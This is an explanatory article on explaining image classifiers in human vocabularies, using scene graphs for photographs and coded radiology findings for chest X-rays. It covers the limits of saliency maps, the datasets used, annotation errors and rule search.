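# Explaining image classifiers through scene graphs and coded descriptions of medical X-rays

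## What it means to explain a classifier in a chosen vocabulary

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and gives a score to each class on a fixed list, such as "bedroom" and "kitchen" for photographs of rooms, or "pleural effusion" (fluid around a lung) and "pneumothorax" (air around a lung) for chest X-rays. It learns its criteria from labelled examples, and they exist only as a very large number of weights. Explaining such a classifier in a chosen vocabulary means describing what its decisions have in common, using words that people already use for the pictures. For photographs, these words describe the objects and how they relate to each other. For X-rays, they describe the findings that a radiologist would put in a report.

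The method requires a set of images that someone has already described in the chosen vocabulary. A researcher runs the classifier on the images alone, without the descriptions, and notes the class it assigns to each. The researcher then looks for what the descriptions in a class share.

### From pixels to a decision

*Saliency-Bench*, a benchmark for visual explanations, defines a classifier as a function from an array of pixel values to a list of numbers, one per class. One example is the DenseNet-121 network that Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained on chest radiographs from an American research hospital in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital*. Its input is a grey image of 320 by 320 pixels, or 102,400 brightness values. Layers of learned filters turn these into a grid of 10 by 10 cells with 1,024 numbers in each cell, one per channel. Each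 channel responds to some pattern learned in training, and none has a name. The network averages each channel over the grid, then computes a weighted sum of these averages for each of 14 findings. It flags a finding if this score passes a preset threshold.

A classifier's feature space is everything it computes with, from the pixel values to those 1,024 channels. A statement like "channel 512 is high in the third cell of the bottom row" could be true and still be of no use to a doctor.

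### What a saliency map leaves out

The usual remedy is a saliency map, which assigns one number to each pixel and appears on screen as a heat map, bright where the pixels counted most towards the score. A common method for making one is Grad-CAM. For a network built like DenseNet-121 the calculation is short enough to write out. Let $A_k(u,v)$ be the value of channel $k$ in grid cell $(u,v)$, and $w_{kc}$ the weight that connects channel $k$ to class $c$. The class activation map is

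$$M_c(u,v) = \sum_k w_{kc}\,A_k(u,v)$$

and Grad-CAM is the positive part of it, up to a constant factor. The class score $z_c$ comes from the same weights and the same channels, averaged over a grid of height $H$ and width $W$, plus a constant $b_c$. Adding up the map over all cells therefore gives the score back:

$$\sum_{u,v} M_c(u,v) = HW\,(z_c - b_c)$$

Chapagai and colleagues conclude that the map spatially rearranges evidence that the score already summarises, so it is not an independent check on the score. In the first formula, the sum over $k$ also reduces the 1,024 channels in each cell to a single number, losing the information that distinguished one kind of pattern from another at that spot. A bright patch at the base of a lung could therefore come from fluid, a tube, or a blurred edge.

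*Choose your Data Wisely* (Dervakos, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that labels a dog in a picture a labrador rather than a golden retriever. A saliency map would highlight the dog's body, as expected. But the map would look the same if the classifier had learned to rely on a red coat because the training pictures happened to include many red labradors. A sentence saying that the classifier relied on coat colour would reveal the mistake.

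Saliency maps are unreliable even at showing where a finding is on a chest X-ray. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), a study led by Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta, tested seven saliency methods on ten common conditions. It found that Grad-CAM fell furthest behind human readers on small findings and on findings with complicated shapes. More recently, Chapagai and colleagues reported results on 520 findings that radiologists had outlined. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline 57.5% of the time for DenseNet-121 and 38.1% of the time for a vision transformer, a newer type of network. When the benchmark's makers asked radiologists to mark one representative point, it fell inside the outline 88.8% of the time.

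A doctor's more practical concern is whether a sensible-looking map means that the flag is right. To measure this, Chapagai and colleagues took the share of each map's brightness that fell within the chest and divided it by the share of the image that the chest covers, so that an evenly spread map scores 1. For DenseNet-121, the typical value was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every hospital, for both correct and wrong flags. As a detector of wrong flags at the training hospital, the ratio scored 0.484, where 0.5 is guessing, while the classifier's own margin of confidence scored 0.646. They suggest this is because a confident false alarm also rests on strong evidence for the finding, and that evidence is also in the chest. However, the ratio is a crude summary of a map, and they did not test how radiologists would use the maps, so a good reader might learn more from them.

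Agreement with a radiologist's box is also a poor guide to what a classifier responds to. In *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, Qiu (2026) moved the box that a saliency map yields without otherwise changing it. The original box clearly beat the moved ones on only two to four of seven findings in one dataset and two of eight in another. For an enlarged heart, a box in a fixed position gets a perfect score, presumably because hearts are all in about the same place. Qiu also built a new kind of map by mixing in a second model that had never been given disease labels. At matched box sizes, this map agreed better with the radiologists' boxes than the standard maps did, but it was the least faithful of the three to what the classifier actually responds to. Qiu tested faithfulness by covering parts of the image and measuring how the classifier's score changed.

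### Images that come with descriptions

Another way to explain a classifier is to choose beforehand a handful of terms for what an image can show. These terms usually come from an ontology, a formal dictionary that records how its terms relate to each other.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation dataset | A set of images that can go into the classifier and that also carry descriptions in the chosen vocabulary | A few hundred chest X-rays, each with a radiologist's findings in coded form |
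| Exemplar | One image from that set, with its description | An X-ray with the entry "pleural effusion, located in the left pleural cavity" |
| Concept | A named category from the vocabulary | "Pleural effusion"; "animal" |
| Relation | A named link between two described things | "Located in"; "riding" |
| Concept hierarchy | The part of the ontology that fixes which concepts are kinds of which others | Every dog is an animal |
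| Scene graph | A description of an image as a graph, with objects as nodes and relations as labelled edges | A node "person", an edge "riding", a node "bicycle" |

An explanation needs relations when a list of objects is not enough to distinguish the classes. A photograph of someone cycling and one of someone standing next to a parked bicycle both contain a person and a bicycle. If the classifier labels the first "driver" and the second "pedestrian", only the edge "riding" distinguishes the two descriptions.

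A description consists of assertions about one image, such as the assertion that a particular animal, snoopy_42, is a dog. Someone has to make these assertions afresh for every picture. The hierarchy contains general statements, such as "all dogs are animals", that hold for every picture in the set, including ones that nobody has described yet. In description logic, the formal language that most of this work uses, the assertions form the ABox and the general statements form the TBox. The hierarchy can be an existing one, such as WordNet for everyday English words or SNOMED CT for clinical terms.

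*Searching for explanations of black-box classifiers in the space of semantic queries*, by Liartis, Dervakos and colleagues, shows why the hierarchy matters with a small example. It uses recordings of coughs, but the same reasoning applies to images. Medical professionals have described five patients. The first has a sore throat, the second has dyspnoea (shortness of breath), the third has both, the fourth has a sore throat and a dry cough, and the fifth has a sore throat and a loose cough. A classifier that receives only the audio advises the last three patients, but not the first two, to seek medical help.

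In the assertions alone, the last three patients share only a sore throat, which the first patient also has, so it doesn't set them apart. But SNOMED CT places dry cough and loose cough under cough, and both cough and dyspnoea under "lung finding". With the hierarchy added, all five decisions fit the rule that a patient with a sore throat and a lung finding gets the advice to seek help, even though no patient's description included the term "lung finding".

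The formal definition consists of a knowledge base, which contains the assertions and the hierarchy, and a mapping from each exemplar to the raw data the classifier needs, here the audio or the pixels. The names of the classifier's classes must not occur in the knowledge base. With X-rays this takes some care, because the class and the finding often share a name. "The classifier flagged effusion" and "the radiologist saw an effusion" have to remain separate statements, or the explanation would be circular.

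### Where the idea comes from

In *Ontology-based explanation of classifiers*, Croce, Cima and colleagues made an early proposal, which they called preliminary, to explain a classifier's behaviour through an ontology. A group at the National Technical University of Athens developed the explanation dataset. The term appears in 2021 in *Semantic Queries Explaining Opaque Machine Learning Classifiers*, where Liartis, Dervakos and colleagues pointed out that collections of annotated images such as Visual Genome could serve as explanation datasets with little extra work. Dervakos, Menis-Mastromichalakis and colleagues formally defined the explanation dataset, with exemplars, in February 2022 in *Computing Rule-Based Explanations of Machine Learning Classifiers using Knowledge Graphs*.

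A month later, in *Conceptual Edits as Counterfactual Explanations*, Filandrianos, Thomas and colleagues presented a simpler version in which each item is an image paired with a set of concepts, without relations. For medicine, they recommended paying experts to describe the data by hand and named SNOMED CT as a possible vocabulary. Dervakos and colleagues introduced X-rays in *Choose your Data Wisely* in 2023. Their motivating example is a set of X-rays that medical professionals have described thoroughly, with the descriptions encoded in standard medical terminology.

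The X-ray example served only as motivation. Filandrianos and colleagues ran their experiments on computer-rendered shapes and everyday photographs. Dervakos and colleagues used photographs of birds, rooms, cyclists and pedestrians, along with cough recordings from a COVID-19 project. Neither paper explains an X-ray classifier, so other evidence is needed to show whether the approach works on X-rays.

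### One decision or a whole class, outputs or internals

A local explanation concerns one decision. Dervakos and colleagues imagine a classifier that labels a picture of an animal in a forest "wild animal" and a picture of an animal in a bedroom "domestic animal". The local explanation for the first picture is the edit that makes its description match that of the second, which is replacing "forest" with "bedroom". They concede that no one has checked what the classifier would do with the first picture if its forest were changed to a bedroom, since the method edits descriptions, not pixels.

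A global explanation covers a whole class, like the rule about sore throats and lung findings. It summarises how the classifier behaves on the exemplars, and it can be stated before the next patient arrives. Before either kind of explanation can be applied to a new image, a person or another program must describe that image.

Methods also differ in how much access to the classifier they need. Grad-CAM needs the model's channels and weights. Rules and edits over an explanation dataset need only the outputs, so they work on a black-box classifier, meaning one whose internal workings the method does not use. The access a method needs is separate from whether it explains in pixels or words. LIME, like Grad-CAM, makes saliency maps, but it needs only outputs. It blanks out patches of the image in many combinations and fits a simple model to the resulting scores.

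Dervakos and colleagues argue for a method that needs only the classifier's outputs, because people outside research can rarely inspect the model they want to explain. They add that errors in the explanation can then come only from the data and the descriptions, where people can find and fix them. This is too optimistic, because a rule can fit every exemplar and still be wrong about the cause. Liartis and colleagues admit that they cannot know whether the classifier uses the meanings in the descriptions. They note that if every patient with a sore throat had also made a short recording, no rule could separate the effect of the sore throat from that of the recording length. More varied exemplars would help with those two, but there may be other overlapping features that nobody thought to describe.

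Dervakos and colleagues set out the core of the procedure in their 2022 paper as describing the items, checking the classifier's outputs on them, and stating what the members of a class have in common. With the later additions, the work runs in this order:

1. Choose the images and describe them, with scene graphs for photographs or standard medical terms for X-rays.
2. Run the classifier on the exemplars and collect the positive set, meaning the exemplars that it assigns to the class in question.
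3. Search for if-then rules whose conditions pick out the positive set as closely as possible.
4. For a single decision, find the smallest change of description that leads to an exemplar with a different decision.
5. Where it is possible to train the model afresh, build the vocabulary into it, as in a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named concepts and then decides from those.
6. Test whether the explanation is true of the classifier, and separately whether it helps the people who read it.

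## Selecting photographs and describing them with scene graphs

An explanation can only use terms that occur in the descriptions or in the hierarchy above them, and can only compare the kinds of image in the dataset. Building an explanation dataset for photographs therefore means choosing where the descriptions come from and which images to include.

### Descriptions from people

The usual starting point is Visual Genome, a collection of about 108,000 photographs with scene graphs from crowd workers. The workers described small regions of each photograph, and the photograph's scene graph combines the graphs of those regions. *Visual Relationship Detection using Scene Graphs* (2020), a survey, reports an average of 21 objects and 18 relations per photograph, while *Relation Regularized Scene Graph Generation* (2022) reports 38 and 22. Nodes and edges carry synsets, which are WordNet's labels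 for single meanings of words, such as car.n.01 for the first noun sense of "car". The synsets link each photograph to WordNet's concept hierarchy without further work.

COCO, another large collection, has 122,218 images with boxes around objects from 80 classes, according to *Measuring Image-Relation Alignment* (Neau, Falomir and colleagues, 2025). It has no annotated relations between objects. Dervakos and colleagues linked its object labels to WordNet automatically with NLTK, a Python library for language processing. WordNet's hierarchy added broader terms to the 80 labels. When they compared bedrooms with kitchens, the terms that distinguished the two included "furniture", "carnivore" and "white goods", which WordNet supplied for beds, dogs and refrigerators.

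Panoptic Scene Graph (PSG) is a dataset of about 49,000 COCO photographs to which annotators added relations of 56 types, according to *SGG-R3* (2026). Neau and colleagues report that researchers consider PSG better annotated than Visual Genome.

A list of objects doesn't help when every image shows the same kind of object. For a classifier of bird species, Dervakos and colleagues used CUB, a set of bird photographs labelled with the birds' attributes, and encoded those labels as a knowledge base. Computer-rendered images are the easiest to describe. Liartis and colleagues used 2,250 pictures of simple solids from CLEVR-Hans3, a dataset that records the size, colour, shape and material of every object.

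The vocabulary should also be limited to what the classifier's input can show. For their cough classifier, Dervakos and colleagues removed terms such as vaccination status, because nobody can hear it in a recording. Similarly, a photograph's caption may mention the city or the year, but a rule that used either would be hard to connect to the pixels.

### Descriptions from programs

Most photographs have no description, but a program called a scene-graph generator can write one. Dervakos and colleagues used a generator for their photographs of cyclists and pedestrians because they found Visual Genome's relations "few and inconsistent". In *Fix Where It Fails*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) distinguish three designs. A two-stage generator detects the objects and then chooses a relation for each candidate pair. A one-stage generator predicts objects and relations together. A multimodal language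 model, which takes in images as well as text, writes the whole graph as text.

The standard test compares the generator's output with human annotations. A relation counts as found only if the relation and both objects have the right names, both objects have the right boxes, and the generator ranks the relation among its top guesses. A box is right if its overlap with the annotator's box is at least half of the area the two cover together. Kim and colleagues allowed 100 guesses per image. On Visual Genome's test images, REACT++, a two-stage generator, found 34.0% of the annotated relations, and EGTR, a one-stage generator, found 35.2%. REACT++ found 39.0% on PSG's test images. When every relation type counts equally, however rare, the Visual Genome figures fall to 18.2% for REACT++ and 10.1% for EGTR. Kim and colleagues then had AI agents rewrite the code around the generators without retraining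 them. The best results rose to 38.8% on Visual Genome and 44.2% on PSG, so even the improved systems missed more than half of the annotated relations.

In *SceneGraphVLM*, Makarov, Gizetdinov and Yudin (2026) asked language models to write complete graphs for PSG images. Their scoring also penalises relations that the annotators did not record. The figures below come from the more lenient of their two scoring methods, in which a second language model checks whether different names, such as "person" and "man", mean the same thing.

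| Model | Objects: share of output that is correct | Objects: share of annotations found | Relations: share of output that is correct | Relations: share of annotations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, no special training | 32.5% | 24.4% | 7.4% | 4.2% |
| Gemini-3-flash, no special training | 49.7% | 50.9% | 15.6% | 17.4% |
| R1-SGG, trained for the task | 61.0% | 57.4% | 11.7% | 40.5% |
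| SceneGraphVLM, trained for the task | 69.0% | 61.1% | 37.2% | 24.1% |

R1-SGG finds the most relations by outputting a great many. The two general models in the table are small, and stronger models have come out since, so current systems may well do better.

These scores also understate how often the graphs are right. As Neau and colleagues point out, annotators leave out many true relations, and several relations can fit the same pair of objects. "Person talking to person" and "person beside person" are often both true, but only the annotator's choice counts as correct. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scene Graph Thinking*, checked graphs against the images. Their pipeline works out relations from the objects' boxes, parts and estimated depth. A stronger model, Gemini-3-Pro, judged 94.5% of 22,029 objects and 92.9% of 26,283 relations correct. Gemini-3-Pro may have made mistakes itself,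 and the check did not measure how much the graphs left out. Still, the gap between 93% and 16% is so wide that much of it must come from the scoring. A good pipeline seems to produce mostly defensible statements that differ from the ones a person would have picked.

Object names are the more reliable part of a scene graph. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) found few recognition errors when recent multimodal models described COCO photographs. Results are much worse on less typical pictures. For rendered indoor scenes, *How Well Do Vision-Language Scene Graphs Serve as Memory* (2026) reports that a model's graphs contained only 24.1% of the object types present, 8.3% of the small objects even at close range, and 1.1% of the relations. The model also repeated naming errors, such as calling a dining table a side table.

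The most common error with relations is attaching the right word to the wrong pair of objects, or in the wrong direction. *EmbodimentSemantic* (2026) found this in simulated scenes of robots handling objects. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) tested for it by swapping the two objects in a question. The answer should then flip, because if the cup is left of the plate, the plate is right of the cup. In 64–93% of the models' left-right and up-down errors, the answer did not flip. Neau and colleagues also measured lower accuracy when one object was much smaller than the other or when the two were far apart.

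For an explanation dataset, a modern model's object names are a reasonable first draft for everyday photographs, but a person should check any relation that the classes might depend on. A typical EGTR error was a generic "on" where the annotator had written "riding", which would erase the difference between a cyclist and someone beside a parked bicycle. *Synthetic Visual Genome* (2025) built its dataset on existing human annotations after GPT-4o confused a car with a stroller and a street with a sidewalk in a trial graph.

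### The 273 desert images

Liartis and colleagues built one explanation dataset from Visual Genome to explain a scene classifier. The classifier was a ResNet-50 network trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of place. Its top prediction is wrong 44.8% of the time. The two classes it confused most on the Places365 test images were "desert sand" and "desert road". They ran the classifier on all of Visual Genome and kept every photograph whose top prediction was one of these two classes. This left 273 exemplars, 139 classified as desert road and 134 as desert sand.

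The next job was to turn each scene graph into assertions. Suppose one photograph shows a car along a road under the sky. (This example is invented, but it follows their format.) Its graph has three nodes and one edge, and becomes nine assertions:

| Part of the scene graph | Assertions |
|---|---|
| The photograph | Exemplar(img), Image(img) |
| Its three objects | depicts(img, a), depicts(img, b), depicts(img, c) |
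| The labels on the nodes | car.n.01(a), road.n.01(b), sky.n.01(c) |
| The edge from the car to the road | along.r.01(a, b) |

The letters a, b and c name these particular objects, so a second car in the same photograph would get its own letter. The order inside the brackets gives the direction of the edge. The list does not include deserts because the knowledge base must not contain the classifier's classes.

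The hierarchy comes from WordNet as a list of general statements such as

$$\text{car.n.01} \sqsubseteq \text{motor\_vehicle.n.01}$$

where the symbol means "is a kind of". From this statement and car.n.01(a), a reasoning program derives motor_vehicle.n.01(a). A photograph of a motorcycle along a road gets the same broader label, so a single condition, "a motor vehicle along a road", now covers both. Relations have a hierarchy too: eating and drinking both come under consuming.

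The finished set had 6,462 named individuals, of which 273 were photographs and 6,189 were objects, or about 23 objects per photograph. It also had 1,155 concepts and 226 relations, counting WordNet's broader terms.

Choosing two classes that the classifier confuses is sensible, because a fault is likely to show there, as it did here. But the choice limits what the rules can explain, because the classifier classified every image in the set as a desert. A rule can separate desert sand from desert road, but it cannot separate either from a beach. Finding out what makes the classifier classify an image as a desert at all would require adding images from other classes.

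### Which images to include

If every road in the set has a car on it, no rule can separate the effect of the road from the effect of the car. It helps to look specifically for photographs of empty roads and of cars parked on sand, because a random sample may contain few of either.

Liartis and colleagues argue for variety using an experiment on a table in which each row lists one mushroom's properties. They drew random sets of rows, found rules for a classifier's decisions on them, and measured how often the rules matched the classifier's decisions on new rows. Agreement was 92.7% with 100 rows, 99.6% with 600 and 100% with 1,000. All the errors with the small sets were misses, because the rules had about 14 conditions each and were too specific to cover new cases. The researchers suggest that small random sets don't contain enough variety to generalise from.

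This evidence is weaker than it looks. Their older, exhaustive search method reached 97.6% on 100 rows, so part of the shortfall comes from the newer search method rather than the sample. They also did not compare a random set with a hand-picked one of the same size. The argument about roads and cars is a better case for variety.

Unusual cases are also useful because classifiers make more mistakes on them, and those mistakes help locate the boundaries between classes. However, a set with many unusual cases doesn't resemble what the classifier normally receives, so a rule that holds for 90% of the matching images in that set might hold for a larger or smaller share of ordinary ones.

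A second set of images is a useful check, because a pattern could come from the explanation dataset instead of the classifier. Dervakos and colleagues took the COCO images that a scene classifier had called bedrooms, and found which changes to their descriptions led to images it had called veterinarians' offices. They repeated the analysis on Visual Genome, got very similar results, and concluded that the bias was in the classifier. The two sets are not fully independent, because Visual Genome took its photographs from COCO's. Their annotations differ, so the check guards against quirks of labelling, but it is weaker against quirks in the choice of pictures.

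### Digits described as lines

Liartis and colleagues also tried to work without any human descriptions. They hand-picked 250 images from MNIST, a standard set of small grey images of handwritten digits, to include both typical and oddly drawn digits. The classifier was right on 99.2% of the full test set but only 73% of these 250.

A program then used ridge detection, which finds thin bright strokes, to describe each digit as a set of lines. For each line, it recorded one of four angles, one of three lengths, which of nine areas of the image the line crossed, and which other lines it met. These facts are easy to verify and can be written in plain English, such as "short line at 45 degrees, bottom centre".

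The rules were nevertheless hard to read. The best rule for zero involved six lines, with an angle for each, positions for five of them and four crossings. The researchers could make sense of it only after they drew it and saw a rough ring. The best rule for five also had six lines but gave positions for only three, so they could not draw it properly and judged it unusable. People recognise a five by its flat top and its belly, but the vocabulary had no terms for either. Liartis and colleagues think that descriptions from people would have avoided some of these problems.

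The digit one exposed another limit of the rules. A typical one is a single upright stroke, which many other digits also contain. A one differs from them by having nothing else, but the rules cannot express this because description logic treats anything missing from a description as unknown, not absent. The best rule for ones that had no exceptions matched only 2 of the 30 images that the classifier had labelled as ones. This convention is still sensible for incomplete descriptions, because an annotator who doesn't mention a road may have overlooked it.

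### How faults in the descriptions show

Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The Devil is in the Labels*, describe three faults in Visual Genome's relations. Annotators leave out obvious relations. They choose at random between synonyms, so one man "has" a shirt and the next is "with" a shirt. They prefer general words to informative ones.

For example, suppose that ten photographs show someone riding a bicycle and that the classifier labels all ten "driver". The annotators wrote "riding" for five of them, "on" for three, and nothing for the other two. A rule that requires "riding" would then match only half of the photographs labeled "driver". The search may instead choose a rule based on something the annotators recorded more reliably, such as a helmet. That rule would appear to reveal how the classifier works, but it would have been chosen because of how the annotators described the photographs.

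Each fault can be recognized by its effect on the rules. When relations are missing, a rule fails to match an image that looks just like the ones it does match. Synonyms split one group of similar images between two weaker rules. They are common in the raw data, where Neau and colleagues count 36,515 different relation names, including "has a small light blue handbag attached to". Labels that are too general produce rules that match nearly everything. Khan, Ilievski and colleagues report in *A Survey of Neurosymbolic Visual Reasoning with Scene Graphs* that "on", "has" and "in" dominate Visual Genome.

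WordNet solves part of this problem. *Fine-Grained is Too Coarse* (2023) merged boxes that overlapped almost completely, then used WordNet's synsets to merge synonymous object names. WordNet's hierarchy does not help with "riding" and "on", because it does not list riding as a way of being on something. Someone has to add that link by hand or correct the annotations.

Deleting the poor labels is simpler, but it removes much of the data. The most common cleaning of Visual Genome keeps 150 kinds of object and 50 kinds of relation, which leaves about 12 objects and 6 relations per image. *Visual Distant Supervision for Scene Graph Generation* (2021) used a stricter scheme that cuts the 50 kinds of relation to 20 by removing general terms such as "near" and "on", unclear ones such as "and", and duplicates such as "laying on", which repeats "lying on". The images it used had an average of nearly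 14 objects but only 2.1 human-labelled relations after this cut.

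## Describing chest X-rays in standard medical terms

Most chest X-rays in hospital archives already have a free-text report, which a radiologist wrote for the doctor who ordered the X-ray. To turn the report into an exemplar, a person or a program has to extract the findings and give each one a code from a medical vocabulary. Errors can arise because the report doesn't match the image or because the codes don't match the report. Most published error rates cover only the second kind.

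### What a coded description contains

An invented report reads, "Small left pneumothorax, smaller than yesterday. Chest drain in place. Possible consolidation in the right lower lobe." A chest drain is a tube that lets air or fluid out from around the lung. Consolidation is a patch of lung filled with fluid or pus instead of air. *PadChest* (Bustos, Salinas and colleagues, 2019) coded X-rays from a Spanish hospital, and the table uses its codes where they exist.

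| Part of the description | In this report | Coded form |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Pneumothorax; consolidation | C2073565; C0521530 |
| Location | Left; right lower lobe | C1261075 for the right lower lobe |
| Certainty | The consolidation is only possible | Usually "present", "uncertain" or "absent" |
| Severity | Small | A grade such as "mild"; PadChest has no code for it |
| Device | Chest drain | C0008034 |
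| Change since an earlier image | The pneumothorax has shrunk | "Improved", "worsened" or "no change" |

A plain list of these codes would not show that the pneumothorax is on the left and the consolidation is on the right. Each finding therefore gets its own node with an edge to its location, as in the scene graph of a photograph.

Some of this information doesn't belong in an explanation. A classifier that receives one image cannot detect that a pneumothorax was larger yesterday, so it is best to leave out changes over time, like vaccination status in the cough example. Diagnoses raise a similar problem. Bustos and colleagues define a finding as something a radiologist can assert from the image alone, and they separately list 19 diagnoses that also depend on other information. Pneumonia is one of these, since doctors diagnose it partly from fever, blood tests and the sound of the lungs.

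Radiologists also often describe a patient's front and side views in the same report. If a fracture shows only on the side view, its code is wrong for a classifier that receives only the front view. For *PadChest-GR* (Coelho de Castro, Bustos and colleagues, 2024), radiologists discarded studies in which a finding needed the side view.

### What the vocabularies allow a rule to express

RadLex is a vocabulary for radiology. SNOMED CT covers all of clinical medicine, including symptoms and treatments that images don't show. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) of the US National Library of Medicine links many vocabularies by giving each meaning one identifier, such as the codes in the table above. *Chest ImaGenome Dataset for Clinical Reasoning* (Wu, Agu and colleagues, 2021) uses UMLS because it includes RadLex's concepts and concepts from outside radiology.

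For explanations, the broader terms above each finding matter more than the codes, as with SNOMED CT's "lung finding" in the cough example. RadLex is a natural choice when every condition should be something a radiologist could point to. UMLS is useful for matching datasets that use different words or languages, but its hierarchies come from many vocabularies that don't always group terms the same way. PadChest and Chest ImaGenome use UMLS codes, but their hierarchies were drawn up by physicians or radiologists.

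Those hierarchies differ, so the rules would differ too. Chest ImaGenome treats consolidation as a kind of lung opacity, while PadChest treats it as a kind of alveolar pattern, which is a kind of infiltrate. A rule that covers consolidation and similar findings would use the term "lung opacity" with Chest ImaGenome and "infiltrates" with PadChest, even if the classifier and the images were the same.

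PadChest also has no term that covers both pneumothorax and pleural effusion but excludes findings elsewhere in the body, because both sit directly under "radiological finding". If a classifier flagged only these two conditions, a rule could not express this with a single finding from PadChest's tree. It might be possible to use a location instead, because PadChest has a separate tree of 104 locations that includes "pleural".

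A hierarchy made for another purpose can mislead. Coelho de Castro and colleagues sorted PadChest's labels into 24 broad groups to draw a balanced sample. Their "nodule" group includes nipple shadows, which are harmless and can look like nodules. This isn't a problem for sampling, but if a rule used the group as a concept, a classifier that responds to nipple shadows could be described as responding to nodules. PadChest's original tree separates the two.

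Bustos and colleagues found no exact UMLS match for some of their labels, including the nasogastric tube, a feeding tube that appears in 5,827 studies. Their tree also lists "adenopathy" (swollen lymph nodes) under two codes, so a program that compares only codes would treat one label as two concepts.

### Where described X-rays come from

PadChest contains 160,868 images from one hospital. Physicians coded 27,593 of the reports by hand, and a neural network trained on their work coded the other 82,338. Bustos and colleagues tested the network on 500 sentences that they had also coded by hand. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of extracted labels that are correct, $P$, with the share of correct labels that the program extracts, $R$:

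$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The score was 0.939 with all labels pooled, but only 0.491 when each label counted equally. The test had 500 sentences for 193 labels, so many rare labels must have appeared once or never, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the pooled score mostly reflects common findings, such as an enlarged heart. Pneumothorax appears in only 440 of the 109,931 studies, and the hand-coded reports are the safer choice for a rule about a finding that rare.

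PadChest-GR is a smaller set that Coelho de Castro and colleagues drew from the hand-coded part. GPT-4 split each report into sentences with one finding each, translated them from Spanish and matched them to the existing codes. Two radiologists then independently compared each abnormal study's image with its report and list of findings. They removed studies whose lists were incomplete and drew boxes around the findings that had a clear location. These checks make it the most trustworthy of the sets that start from reports. However, it has only 10 images with a pneumothorax and 7 with a chest drain, which is too few to separate their effects.

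Chest ImaGenome, the closest equivalent of Visual Genome, provides a scene graph for each of 242,072 images from MIMIC-CXR, a large American collection of X-rays with reports. The nodes in each graph are up to 29 regions of the chest and the findings or devices in them. Wu and colleagues' program searched each sentence of the reports for 271 terms, worked out whether the radiologist had affirmed or denied each one, and attached it to a region named in the same sentence. Some reports begin with a trainee's preliminary reading, so Wu and colleagues recommend using the later statement when two conflict.

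Clinicians checked the graphs for 500 patients. For findings and their regions, 93.8% of the program's statements were correct, and it found 93.9% of all the correct statements. Each report has about 33 statements, so roughly two are wrong and two are missing. The true error rate may be higher, because the clinicians corrected the program's output instead of starting from scratch. Most of the wrong statements named the wrong side, since radiologists often name the side in one sentence and the finding in another. A rule that depends on left or right is therefore suspect. For changes since the previous image, the program found only 76.2% of the correct statements.

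*Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) used the dataset's hand-checked part to test whether a model looks at the right regions. Müller, Jungmann and colleagues (2025) published newer scene graphs for MIMIC-CXR in *MIMIC-Ext-CXR-QBA*. According to *MI-CXR* (2026), each observation in these graphs has a region, a side, a certainty, any change over time and scores for extraction quality. A user can therefore drop doubtful statements before searching for rules.

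*RadGraph* (Jain, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) labels the words of a report rather than regions of the image. Radiologists marked each body part and observation in 600 reports, and classed every observation as definitely present, uncertain or definitely absent. Three relations connect the marked words: "located at", "modify" (as "small" modifies "effusion") and "suggestive of". A model trained on 500 of these reports then annotated 220,763 more from MIMIC-CXR. *RadGraph2* (2023) adds labels for changes, such as a worsened condition or a new device, and has 800 annotated reports. RadGraph-XL covers CT and MRI scans as well as chest X-rays, and has over 2,300 reports according to *HARE* (2025).

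For VinDr-CXR, radiologists drew boxes on the images and named the abnormality in each box, so the labels don't depend on what a busy doctor chose to write in a report. *VinDr-CXR-VQA* (2025) added questions and answers for about 4,400 of the images.

Matching a list of phrases against the reports takes much less work. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) did this for 35,893 images from MIMIC-CXR in *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*, to train a model that predicts concepts before it classifies an image. One radiologist spent about 20 minutes listing phrases that point to lung cancer, four other conditions or a healthy chest, and grouped them into 17 concepts. *CoRPA* (2025), by the same team, gives the full list. For example, "nodular opacity" and "nodular density" both count as "nodule", and "the hilus appears enlarged" counts as "irregular hilum"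 (the hilum is where the airways and blood vessels enter the lung).

The list covers what a radiologist looks for when making these diagnoses. None of its 17 concepts is a device, so an explanation in this vocabulary cannot include a chest drain, even if the classifier responds strongly to one.

| Source | Size | Who made the descriptions | Structure | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PadChest | 160,868 images | Physicians for a quarter of the reports, a neural network for the rest | Codes for findings, diagnoses and locations, arranged in trees | F1 of 0.94 with labels pooled, 0.49 with labels weighted equally |
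| PadChest-GR | 4,555 studies | GPT-4, checked by 14 radiologists | One sentence per finding, with boxes, locations and change | Median overlap of 0.53 between two readers' boxes |
| Chest ImaGenome | 242,072 images | A rule-based program | Scene graph of chest regions and what they contain | F1 of 0.94 for findings, 0.80 for changes |
| RadGraph | 600 reports by hand, about 221,000 by a model | Radiologists, then a model trained on their work | Graph of the words in the report | F1 for relations of 0.82 at one hospital, 0.73 at another |
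| Rafferty and colleagues' phrase list | 35,893 images | A program, using one radiologist's phrases | 17 concepts, each present or not | No figure for the matching |

### How far radiologists and programs agree

Radiologists don't always agree on what a report means. Jain and colleagues had two radiologists mark the relations in the same 50 reports from MIMIC-CXR, and their agreement had an F1 of 0.947. On 50 reports from Stanford Hospital, it was only 0.745. The model scored 0.73 on the Stanford reports, almost as high as the agreement between the radiologists, so a perfect score there may not mean much.

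There is less evidence about disagreement over the images. When two readers drew boxes for the same finding in PadChest-GR, the overlap was a median of 53% of the total area their boxes covered. Some of the difference is stylistic, because one reader may draw a single large box where another draws several small ones. The readers also knew from the report which finding to look for, so the figure reflects disagreement about where a finding is, not whether it is present. On whether a finding is present, Bustos and colleagues cite earlier research in which up to 30% of pneumonia diagnoses based on symptoms and a chest X-ray were false positives, with a similar figure for false negatives. Other findings are probably easier to determine, since diagnosing pneumonia depends so much on information outside the image.

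If radiologists disagree about a finding, some exceptions to a rule will come from the descriptions. For example, the classifier may have responded to a faint consolidation that the reporting radiologist dismissed.

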